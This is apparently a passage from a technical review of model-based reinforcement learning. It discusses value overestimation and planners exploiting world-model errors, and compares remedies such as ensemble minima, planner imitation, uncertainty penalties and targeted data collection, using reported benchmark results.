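Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on four simulated control tasks and compared its value estimates at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes. The policy network acted alone in these episodes, because the value function is meant to predict that network's return.

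| Task | Numbers in one action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159 percent means the estimate was almost 23 times the actual return. The error is probably so large partly because the policy network earned very little when it acted alone.

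On the running task, Lin and colleagues also varied how far the search looked ahead. With a one-step search, the overestimation grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With a three-step search, it grew faster at first and then slowed down, and the agent eventually performed better. Their bounds imply that an H-step search is $\gamma^{H-1}(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^H)$ times as sensitive to value errors as a greedy policy, which is about 0.33 for γ = 0.99 and H = 3.

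They also argue that the mismatch feeds on itself. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference between the returns of the searching agent and its policy network after k rounds of training, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the largest value error. Leaving out the terms for model and search errors, their bound is

$$\delta_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[(1+\gamma^H)\,\delta_{k-1} + \frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma^{H-1})}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_{k-1}\Big].$$

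With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, this bound allows the gap to grow 66-fold in a single round, but it does not show that the gap grows at all. A second theorem states that two policies with a large gap in return must differ in their action probabilities, but this guarantee is also weak. For rewards between 0 and 1, even the largest possible gap, 100, implies a total variation distance of only 0.005 between them. The evidence for the mismatch therefore comes from the measurements.

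### Bringing the policy and the planner together

TD-M(PC)2 adds one term to the policy network's training objective, which rewards it for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose. The network maximizes the average of

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a\,|\,s) + \beta \log \mu(a\,|\,s),$$

where μ is the planner's action distribution, which the agent stores along with each step. The α term encourages varied actions, and β sets the strength of the new term. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and clearly reduced overestimation on all four tasks. After two million steps, it had more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on humanoid tasks with hands, but on seven dog and humanoid tasks without hands the average improved only slightly. A version that dropped Q from the objective and only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it.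 This suggests that avoiding untried actions matters more than the exact way the policy improves.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, proposed a similar remedy after comparing TD-MPC2's policy network with its planner. The two performed about equally well on an easy walking robot, but the network performed far worse on a running humanoid and a running dog. Their method, BMPC, trains the policy network to imitate the planner's action distribution. Old plans become outdated as the model improves, so BMPC replans for 20 stored steps at every tenth update. The replanned steps make up only 0.8 percent of the samples it trains on, and replanning adds 10 to 20 percent to the training time.

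BMPC's ablations, run on only two tasks, suggest that the benefit of an imitating network comes from its effect on the value function rather than from better proposals for the search. Performance improved when the value targets used the imitating network, but not when Wang and colleagues used that network only to propose plans and kept learning values from the original network.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, also train the policy to match the planner. Because the planner's stored actions vary in quality, their method, BOOM, gives more weight to those with high values. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same mismatch between policy and planner but treats search and policy improvement as a single process, which gradually refines random actions into good ones.

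Another approach is to keep the planner's action distribution close to the policy network's, as *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* does. Lin and colleagues object that this restricts exploration, one of the main reasons to collect data with search.

*Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version. Its search simulates the consequences of several actions proposed by the policy, scores each action by averaging its direct Q value with a value computed from the simulated steps, and executes the best one. On two sets of simulated robot manipulation tasks, this method learned faster and performed better than strong earlier methods. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to the better choice of actions. They train the policy and values only on real experience, which keeps the model's errors from building up in them. TD-MPC2's value targets also use real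 rewards and next states, so the restriction to the policy's own proposals probably matters more for this mismatch than training on real experience.

### Adding search to a method that worked without it

TD-M(PC)2, BMPC and BOOM all started with an agent built for search. Chang and colleagues, who used a chain of states to show that search can fail even with perfect predictions, instead added search to MR.Q, an agent that already worked well without it. MR.Q learns to predict next states and rewards only to obtain a useful internal representation, and a policy network chooses its actions. Its learned components resemble TD-MPC2's, so the researchers could give it the same MPPI search.

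Adding search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks, while TD-MPC2 did better with search than without it on 12 of the same 17. The difference did not come from a less accurate model, since MR.Q had the smaller error in predicted states on 13 tasks and in predicted plan values on 11. Chang and colleagues measured these errors at states the trained agents visited. As with Pandya's two models, similar accuracy there does not guarantee similar accuracy on the plans a search considers.

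They then compared the agents' value estimates with the returns the agents obtained. For agents with search, this meant their returns while searching, which is a harder test for overestimation than the one Lin and colleagues used. Agents usually earn more with search than with the policy network alone, so a value function that exactly predicted the network's returns would underestimate the returns with search. MR.Q with search still overestimated in nearly every environment.

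Their own method, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their ten estimates, both in the target and for the final value in search:

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

This extends the minimum of two critics, which MR.Q already used in its targets. Chang and colleagues preferred it to imitating the planner because the planner's choices are an unstable target, changing much more during training than the policy network's. MRS.Q also drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions, normalizes predicted states to keep them from drifting, and puts more weight on accurately predicting when an episode ends.

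The table gives average scores after a million steps, over ten training runs per task. Scores on the five Gym tasks are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches TD3. Scores on the 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks and the 13 HumanoidBench tasks, the latter run both with and without hands, are returns divided by 1,000.

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
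|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)2 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

On Gym, MRS.Q recovers everything that plain search lost, but its lead over MR.Q without search is small and the 95 percent intervals overlap (1.46 to 1.60 against 1.41 to 1.52). The clearest gain is on the humanoid with hands, where the score rises from 44 to 783 in the running task and from 165 to 812 in the walking task. Plain search already helped somewhat on this benchmark, so it does not always do harm. The humanoid comparison is not perfectly controlled, because MR.Q repeated each action for two time steps while MRS.Q chose a new one at every step.

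On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q does worse than MR.Q, which does not use search, and their intervals do not overlap. BMPC, which imitates the planner, has the highest score there. Search is also slow. A million steps on one Gym task took 10 hours with MR.Q and 53 with MRS.Q. Most of the extra time went to search, since MR.Q with ten value functions and no search took 16 hours.

### Which changes made the difference

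MRS.Q differs from MR.Q with search in several ways, so Chang and colleagues changed one feature of MRS.Q at a time, using five training runs per task.

| Version of MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 value functions | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 5 value functions | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
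| 20 value functions | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Minimum of a random two of the ten | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Average of the ten in search | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| With action noise | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Without normalized states | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

MRS.Q scores 0.91 on Gym with only two value functions, while MR.Q with search scores 0.67. The smaller changes therefore account for roughly 0.24 of the improvement, and going from two value functions to ten adds another 0.63.

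Taking the minimum helps in search as well as in training. If the targets still use the minimum but the search averages the ten values, the Gym score drops to 0.82. The paper's summary of the ablations gives this drop as 0.33, but its scores for individual tasks imply 0.72. On the humanoid with hands, the same change lowers the score by 0.19. Normalizing the predicted states improved results on Gym but worsened them on both humanoid benchmarks, so it does not explain the large gain on the humanoid with hands.

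Chang and colleagues also had TD-MPC2 use the minimum over ten value functions. Its scores rose on all four benchmarks, to 0.48 on Gym, 0.81 on DeepMind Control, 0.60 on the humanoid without hands and 0.33 with hands, though the Gym gain is uncertain because its interval includes zero. TD-M(PC)2, BMPC and BOOM all build on TD-MPC2, so this version is a fairer comparison for them than MRS.Q is. It beats all three only on the humanoid without hands, so the evidence does not show that taking a minimum is generally better than imitating the planner. Much of MRS.Q's advantage, especially on Gym, comes from starting with MR.Q, which already scored 1.46 without search.

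### Tasks where pessimism costs performance

The DeepMind Control average hides opposite trends. These are the scores of MRS.Q with different numbers of value functions on four of the suite's tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Task | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 464 | 814 | 915 | 915 |
| Humanoid, walking | 527 | 818 | 833 | 811 |
| Acrobot, swinging up | 604 | 516 | 468 | 304 |
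| Hopper, hopping | 379 | 362 | 267 | 149 |

More value functions helped the humanoid but steadily hurt the acrobot and the hopper, probably because the minimum over more estimates is lower, which discourages the search from exploring unfamiliar actions. Chang and colleagues offer another explanation for the small benefit on this benchmark overall. Its tasks mostly give frequent rewards and do not end when the robot falls, so overestimation may do less damage.

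Evers (2026) found in *EfficientTDMPC* that the effect of a different form of pessimism also depended on the task. The method builds on BMPC and predicts each plan's return with several dynamics models, averaging the results over models and lookahead depths. When it plans again for stored steps, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among its estimates. Evers tried five penalty strengths, from 0 to 30. Moderate penalties improved walking for the humanoid with hands and had mixed effects on a reaching task, while large ones worsened the dog's running performance.

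Evers also tested whether averaging over dynamics models makes the planner exploit model errors less. Over 512 stored states, the thesis compares how much each planner's chosen action was predicted to improve on the policy's action. Planning on the averaged return reduced how much the planner exploited errors in any single model. Averaging can do this without lowering the value of every unfamiliar action, as long as the models make different errors.

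### Does overestimation cause the poor performance?

Chang and colleagues found that search improved MR.Q only on Ant, where it caused the least overestimation. TD-MPC2's overestimation was also high in the five environments where its policy network did better without search. But part of this pattern may arise because they express the error as a percentage of the actual return. Anything that lowers the return raises this percentage, unless the estimates fall proportionally. On Walker2d, adding search cut MR.Q's score from 6,039 to 169. An agent that failed this badly for a reason unrelated to overestimation could also appear to overestimate severely.

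The ablations are stronger evidence, because they test how changing the agent's pessimism affects its performance. The most informative one replaces the minimum with an average in the search but keeps the same rule for training the value functions, and the agent still does much worse on Gym. However, besides lowering values that are too high, the minimum steers the search away from actions on which the value functions disagree, even if their average is correct. Chang and colleagues reported value errors for the complete MRS.Q but not for the ablated versions, so their results do not show whether overestimation rose when performance fell.

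They also timed MR.Q with ten value functions and no search but did not report its score, so it is unclear how much of the gain on the humanoid with hands comes from search and how much from the larger ensemble. The collapse of MR.Q on Gym is easier to explain, since adding search caused it and adding more value functions largely reversed it. A probable cause is value inflation that varies between plans.

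### Values at the edge of short rollouts

Agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new provide a more direct test. Many train a dynamics model on the data, simulate k steps from recorded states, and learn a value function from the simulated steps. They keep these rollouts short to limit compounding error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) showed that short rollouts can inflate values even if every simulated step is correct.

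Suppose that the block is at least 10 cm from the target in every recorded state, that it moves at most 2 cm per step, and that rollouts last three steps. A simulated block can then get within 5 cm of the target only on the third and last step. The agent uses the value of that final state in targets but never simulates an action from it, so it never updates that value. Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach" for states that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach sooner. If the value function overrates one of these states, the policy learns to head for it, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

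In TD-MPC2, the agent has data on the state but not on the policy's action. Here it has no data on any action from the state. In both cases, the target depends on a value that the data never correct.

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics in existing methods with the exact simulator and left everything else unchanged. The table compares MOBILE, the strongest of these methods, with their own method, RAVL, on datasets collected with moderately good policies. Scores are normalized so that an expert gets about 100.

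| Task | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

MOBILE subtracts a penalty where its dynamics models are uncertain. Uncertainty is usually high far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalty happens to keep their values down. With exact dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes and nothing restrains those values, though HalfCheetah is barely affected. RAVL instead takes the minimum over several value functions, as MRS.Q does, and keeps working with exact dynamics.

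Exaggerated rewards could not have caused the inflation. On Walker2d without any penalty, the simulated rewards stayed below 10, but they would have had to be around 100 million to produce values as high as those learned.

To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a task in which a point moves across a plane. Episodes last 30 steps, but rollouts last only 10. The agent improved at first, but then its values grew without limit, and it ended up ignoring the rewards and heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task when the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states used in training. They changed neither the dynamics nor the rollout length, so wrong values at those few states must have caused the failure. This is stronger causal evidence than the studies of TD-MPC2 and MR.Q provide, although it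 comes from a toy task without a planner.

Where a rollout ends therefore determines which values the agent has to trust. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adjusts the depth of imagined rollouts, likewise notes that stopping earlier shifts reliance from the model to the value function without removing the error. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for the standard benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach errors dominate there. For tasks that are harder to model, where an agent may need to guard against model errors as well, they suggest combining RAVL's minimum with a penalty for uncertain dynamics.

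## Corrections to the model and to the planner

A penalty for uncertain dynamics requires an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers usually estimate this by training several dynamics models and checking where they disagree. Other corrections restrict the search or change the model's training data. The basic methods date from 2018 to 2020, and much of the later work modifies one of their components.

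### Averaging over several dynamics models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, which plans with an ensemble of five networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded steps and outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state. The Gaussian's width reflects randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. Disagreement among the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

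PETS scores a plan by simulating it from 20 copies of the current state, using predictions drawn from the networks, and averaging the returns. It searches for the best plan with CEM, replans after every action, and retrains the networks after every trial.

PETS averages the returns predicted by its five networks and does not penalize disagreement between them. An error that only one network makes therefore has a fifth of the weight. If one network predicts a return of 24 for the fast push and the other four correctly predict 9, the average is 12, so the overestimate falls from 15 to 3. If the networks' errors are independent and equal in size, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error to 45 percent of a single network's, and the overestimate from picking the best of a given set of plans shrinks by the same factor.

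On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as SAC and 1/125 as much as PPO, two standard methods that do not use a world model. The ensemble did best on three of four tasks, and a single network that did not predict distributions generally did worst. How PETS passed uncertainty from step to step mattered much less than the choice of model. These comparisons measured returns, so they do not show how much of the gain came from less overestimation.

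### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Averaging alone can still favour a plan on which the networks disagree widely. Suppose that five networks predict the returns of the arm's two pushes, and the planner subtracts one standard deviation of their predictions from the average:

| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Penalized score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
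| Slow push | 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1, 12.2 | 12 | 0.16 | 11.84 | 11 |
| Fast push | 9, 11, 15, 16, 19 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The planner would choose the fast push based on the average alone, but with the penalty it chooses the slow push, which is actually better. Any penalty weight above 0.52 is enough to change the choice.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied a penalty at every simulated step to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The policy trains on the reward

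$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $U(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of u that policy π collects in the model. The theory assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error in every state and for every action. With a suitable λ, the model's return $\hat J(\pi)$ then differs from the true return $J(\pi)$ by at most $\lambda U(\pi)$, so the penalized return $\tilde J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi)$ never exceeds the true return. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return, then for any other policy π

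$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The theory requires a very large λ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, with model error measured in total variation, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1. In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ and set u to the largest standard deviation predicted by any network, which is not guaranteed to bound the error. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates this family of penalties with disagreement among networks, but the original measure can also penalize ordinary randomness.

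Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO beat a similar method without a penalty on 11 of the datasets, and the average score rose from 23.5 to 36.7. The exception was a hopper dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, where the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. Imitating the data scored 112 on that dataset.

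The penalty still let the agent go beyond recorded behaviour. Given data from a running robot and a new reward for jumping, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

### Stopping simulated plans in unknown territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It compares the predictions of four networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a set amount. A simulated plan that reaches an unknown pair moves to a halt state, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. Under MOPO, by contrast, a plan can cross an uncertain region and return.

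The guarantee for MOReL assumes that the model is accurate wherever the detector classifies an action as known. Under this assumption, a policy's return in the pessimistic model cannot greatly exceed its true return. Kidambi and colleagues found that the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the true return during training. Without the halt state, performance often deteriorated after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy had started to exploit the model.

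MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset. On the 12 datasets that Yu and colleagues used, it averaged 64.4 against MOPO's 36.6. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the gap does not show that halting is better than a gradual penalty. Pessimism can keep an agent from relying on bad predictions, but it does not add data about good behaviour. When the data came from an untrained random policy instead of a partly trained one, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on the hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant.

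The halt state remains in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated trajectories in unreliable regions, which is equivalent to a halt state with a reward of zero. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would normally earn a positive return. In a task where every step has a negative reward, halting would look better than continuing.

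### When all the models share an error

The networks in the earlier example disagreed about the fast push, but they all learned from the same log of careful pushes, so they may all make the same wrong prediction about a clipped corner. Suppose they predict 13.8, 13.9, 14.0, 14.1 and 14.2 for the fast push. The standard deviation is 0.16, the same as for the slow push, so the penalized scores are 13.84 for the fast push and 11.84 for the slow one. The planner picks the fast push and gets 9. No value of λ would change this, because the penalty lowers both scores equally.

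More generally, suppose that each of B networks has an error with standard deviation σ, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected variance among their predictions is (1−ρ)σ², while the variance of their average error is

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

With σ = 5, ρ = 0.99 and five networks, the predictions typically differ by 0.5, but their average is typically wrong by 5, and adding more networks barely reduces that error.

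*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot, which uses a MOPO-style penalty based on disagreement among its networks. Disagreement was higher where errors were larger, but it understated their size even one step ahead. The released version also gives every network the same averaged prediction as input for the next step, so disagreement does not grow along the trajectory as the error does. Letting each network continue from its own predictions partly fixed this. Rescaling the error estimates made them realistic for ordinary errors but still too small for large ones, and a planner that searches for high scores tends to select plans with large errors.

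*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that model uncertainty is a poor signal of risk. In its experiments, a simulated robot had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles. A three-network ensemble predicted more accurately on average than a single learned model, with a mean squared error of 0.90 over ten steps against 1.47, but the planner collided in 38 percent of episodes with the ensemble and 14 percent with the single model.

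### A pessimistic score can still be too high

Write a plan's prediction as its true return V plus an error e. The planner maximizes

$$V + (e - \lambda u),$$

so it favours plans whose error exceeds the penalty. The optimizer's curse now applies to e − λu instead of e.

In the earlier example, 990 routine plans and 10 unusual ones are all equally good, but the prediction errors have standard deviations of 0.5 for routine plans and 3 for unusual ones. Suppose the planner knows these standard deviations exactly and uses them as u. It picks an unusual plan 97 percent of the time without a penalty, 59 percent with λ = 1, and 13 percent with λ = 2. Even at λ = 2, the winning pessimistic score is too high by 0.76 on average. A bound two standard deviations below the prediction is too high for only 2.3 percent of plans, but that is about 23 plans out of 1,000, and the search selects the plan with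 the highest bound.

λ would have to be 3.24 to bring the average score of the best routine plan down to its true return, and about 3.8 with 9,000 independent plans. A penalty tuned with a small search may therefore be too weak for a larger one. MOPO's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that u bounds the error everywhere, so the bound holds whichever plan the search selects.

### Shorter rollouts and plans close to the data

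Short simulations limit how much model errors can compound. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduces MBPO, which starts from states the agent has visited and simulates k steps with a random member of an ensemble of models. The policy and value function then train on many of these short rollouts.

Janner and colleagues bound how much the return computed from these rollouts can exceed the policy's true return. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, $\epsilon_m$ the model's error under the new policy, and h the effective horizon. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is

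$$\gamma^k h^2\,\epsilon_\pi + k h\,\epsilon_m.$$

One more simulated step lowers the first term by $\gamma^k h\,\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $h\,\epsilon_m$, so it is worth taking if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. A more cautious version of the bound assumes that the model's error grows by $2\epsilon_\pi$ under the new policy. The condition then never holds, so the best rollout length is zero. Janner and colleagues measured the error and found that it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, which can justify a longer rollout. With γ = 0.99 and a model error half as large as $\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is 69 steps.

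In experiments, much shorter rollouts worked well. On the hopper, increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse even though the model was fairly accurate at that length, and 500-step rollouts failed. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. The model also tended to underestimate the policy's real return, so there was little sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors. However, MBPO can collect new data. When agents learned from fixed datasets, Sims and colleagues found that short rollouts could inflate the values of states where the rollouts ended.

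*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of MBPO's rollouts based on where the model seems reliable, instead of setting one safe horizon for the whole task.

A planner can also prefer actions that are common in its data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use a planner that picks each action with probability

$$\pi(a\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \hat\pi_b(a\,|\,x)\, e^{\hat u(x,a)/\beta},$$

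where $\hat\pi_b$ is the estimated frequency of action a in scene x, $\hat u$ is its predicted value, and β sets how closely the planner follows the data. Suppose that 50 percent of recorded pushes are slow and 2 percent are fast. With predictions of 12 and 14 and β = 1, the planner picks the fast push only 0.04 × e² = 0.30 times as often as the slow one. With β = 0.5, it picks the fast push 2.2 times as often. This rule can catch an error that all networks share, since it counts recorded actions instead of measuring disagreement.

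A penalty on plans that stray from the training data can reject good plans just because they are rare. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a model's error does not necessarily grow with distance from the data. The paper also suggests that accurate predictions for unfamiliar actions may be one reason offline model-based methods work.

Other planners limit the set of candidates more directly. Some search only around a learned policy's proposals, as *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* does, and others average retrieved demonstrations, as Jia and colleagues did in one comparison. Quantilizers instead limit how the planner selects, by choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted policy's proposals. All of these methods depend on the allowed candidates including a good plan.

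### Executing plans and retraining

If the arm tries the fast push and gets a return of 9, the retrained model can lower its prediction from 14. The planner then chooses the slow push. PETS gets this correction automatically because the agent acts on its plans between rounds of training. As in Q-learning, underrated options rarely get the same correction because the agent avoids them.

Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing new data on Language-Table, a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table. The training data had one default action per situation, and only 0.5 percent of clips showed any other action. Each method got 300 new clips. Before the new data, regret was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best available action and 1 means choosing at random.

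| Actions in the new clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| Actions with too few recordings | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| The action the model is most uncertain about | 0.38 |
| More of the original behaviour | 0.38 |
| Actions from the planner that stays near the data | 0.41 |

Retraining on the actions the model rated highest removed more than half of the regret, but collecting data on the missing actions worked better. Collecting data where the model was most uncertain was no better than recording more of the original behaviour. Uniform collection did well because almost every action lacked data. When some situations had less data than others, adding new clips to those situations was more efficient than spreading the clips evenly.

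Pandya's results with broader training data on PushT point the same way.

### Choosing among three remedies

Kim and colleagues combined data collection with two other remedies in a procedure called CURE. It gives more weight to rare training examples (upweight), simulates each action more often (rollout), or collects new clips (explore). A certificate decides which remedy to use. For a planner π and an alternative action b, it is

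$$\text{predicted gain of } \pi \text{ over } b \;-\; \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\rVert.$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ estimates the model's typical error in comparing actions. Each weight α is the probability that a planner takes an action, divided by that action's frequency in the data, so rare actions get large weights.

Suppose the model predicts that the fast push beats the slow push by 2, with $\hat\varepsilon$ = 0.5. If each makes up half of the data, the distance between their weights is √(1/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 2, and the certificate is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If fast pushes make up only 2 percent of the data and slow pushes still make up half, the distance is √(1/0.02 + 1/0.5) = 7.2. The certificate is then 2 − 0.5 × 7.2 = −1.6, so the data no longer support the predicted advantage.

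If no version of the model passes, CURE collects clips of poorly covered actions. If several pass, it keeps the one with the largest margin. It then runs extra simulations for actions that have enough data but whose predicted values are too close to separate.

On Language-Table, 22 percent of decisions passed the certificate and had an average regret of 0.06, while the rest averaged 0.38. Picking the same share of decisions by the image quality of the predicted videos gave a regret of 0.49, higher than the regret of the decisions left out. When data are scarce, few decisions pass the certificate, only 4 percent at the lowest level of coverage. The certificate also compares a single decision only with actions that have enough data, so it cannot rule out that a rarely recorded action is better.

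The table shows average regret over four sets of tasks, including real robot videos, when 0.5, 5 or 25 percent of the recorded clips departed from the default action.

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Upweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More simulations only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New data only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic score, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
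| Pessimistic score, ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At the lowest coverage, the pessimistic planners also received the new clips, so "new data only" is the fair baseline for them. Pessimism with one model did slightly worse than this baseline, and pessimism with ten models did slightly better. CURE uses only one model, but its regret was 10 to 25 percent lower than the ten-model planner's.

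Upweighting works only if the data contain at least a few examples of the needed actions. On Language-Table with 5 percent coverage, it lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and further training on the actions the planner tends to choose lowered regret to 0.14. With 0.5 percent coverage, upweighting had no effect. It can also make results worse, because a few heavily weighted clips make training noisy. On one task where an arm pushes a block, upweighting raised regret even with good coverage, and CURE kept the standard model.

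More search helped only where there were data. Scoring 128 actions instead of 16 cut the reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 at 5 percent coverage. At 0.5 percent, the standard model's regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Repeated simulations can average out randomness in the predictions but not a consistent error.

In all these experiments, the planner chose one action for the whole video. The experiments did not test a search that builds long action sequences step by step, which has many more opportunities to find errors in the model.

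### Repairing a model with human comparisons

New recordings can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing people pairs of simulated trajectories and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which is more successful could reinforce the model's errors. In a simulated maze, for example, people might prefer a path that goes through a wall because it reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven.

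The training method adapts the one that companies use to train language models on human preferences. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to trajectory σ, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\ell(\sigma_1)-\ell(\sigma_0)}}.$$

Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to passing through a wall and 0.1 to stopping at it. It then predicts only a 10 percent chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. If the person does choose stopping, training on that answer shifts probability from passing through to stopping.

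A comparison contains much less information than a recorded outcome. Learning small puzzle games from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and asks mainly about states where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted steps in mazes rose as follows:

| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
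|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons about randomly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. Disagreement was thus a useful guide to these models' errors, but an error that all the networks share would cause little disagreement and therefore lead to few questions.

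A program with access to the true dynamics gave all the answers, so the experiments do not show how well RENEW works when people give the answers and make mistakes. The experiments also measured prediction errors rather than a planner's returns. Repairing 95 percent of steps may not be enough if the planner favors plans that include the other 5 percent.

### Pessimism and exploration

Pessimism can prevent the agent from finding a better plan. Suppose the arm could nudge the block before pushing it, and this plan would return 16. The networks' predictions average 16, with a standard deviation of 5. With λ = 1 the new plan scores 11, so the planner chooses the slow push, which scores 11.84, and loses 5 in true return. The agent would soon learn how good the new plan is if it could safely try it. Because pessimism keeps the agent from trying it, the networks continue to disagree.

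An exploring agent adds a bonus for disagreement instead of a penalty. Plan2Explore, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, rewards an agent for reaching states where the models in its ensemble disagree. The data it collects there improve the model for later tasks.

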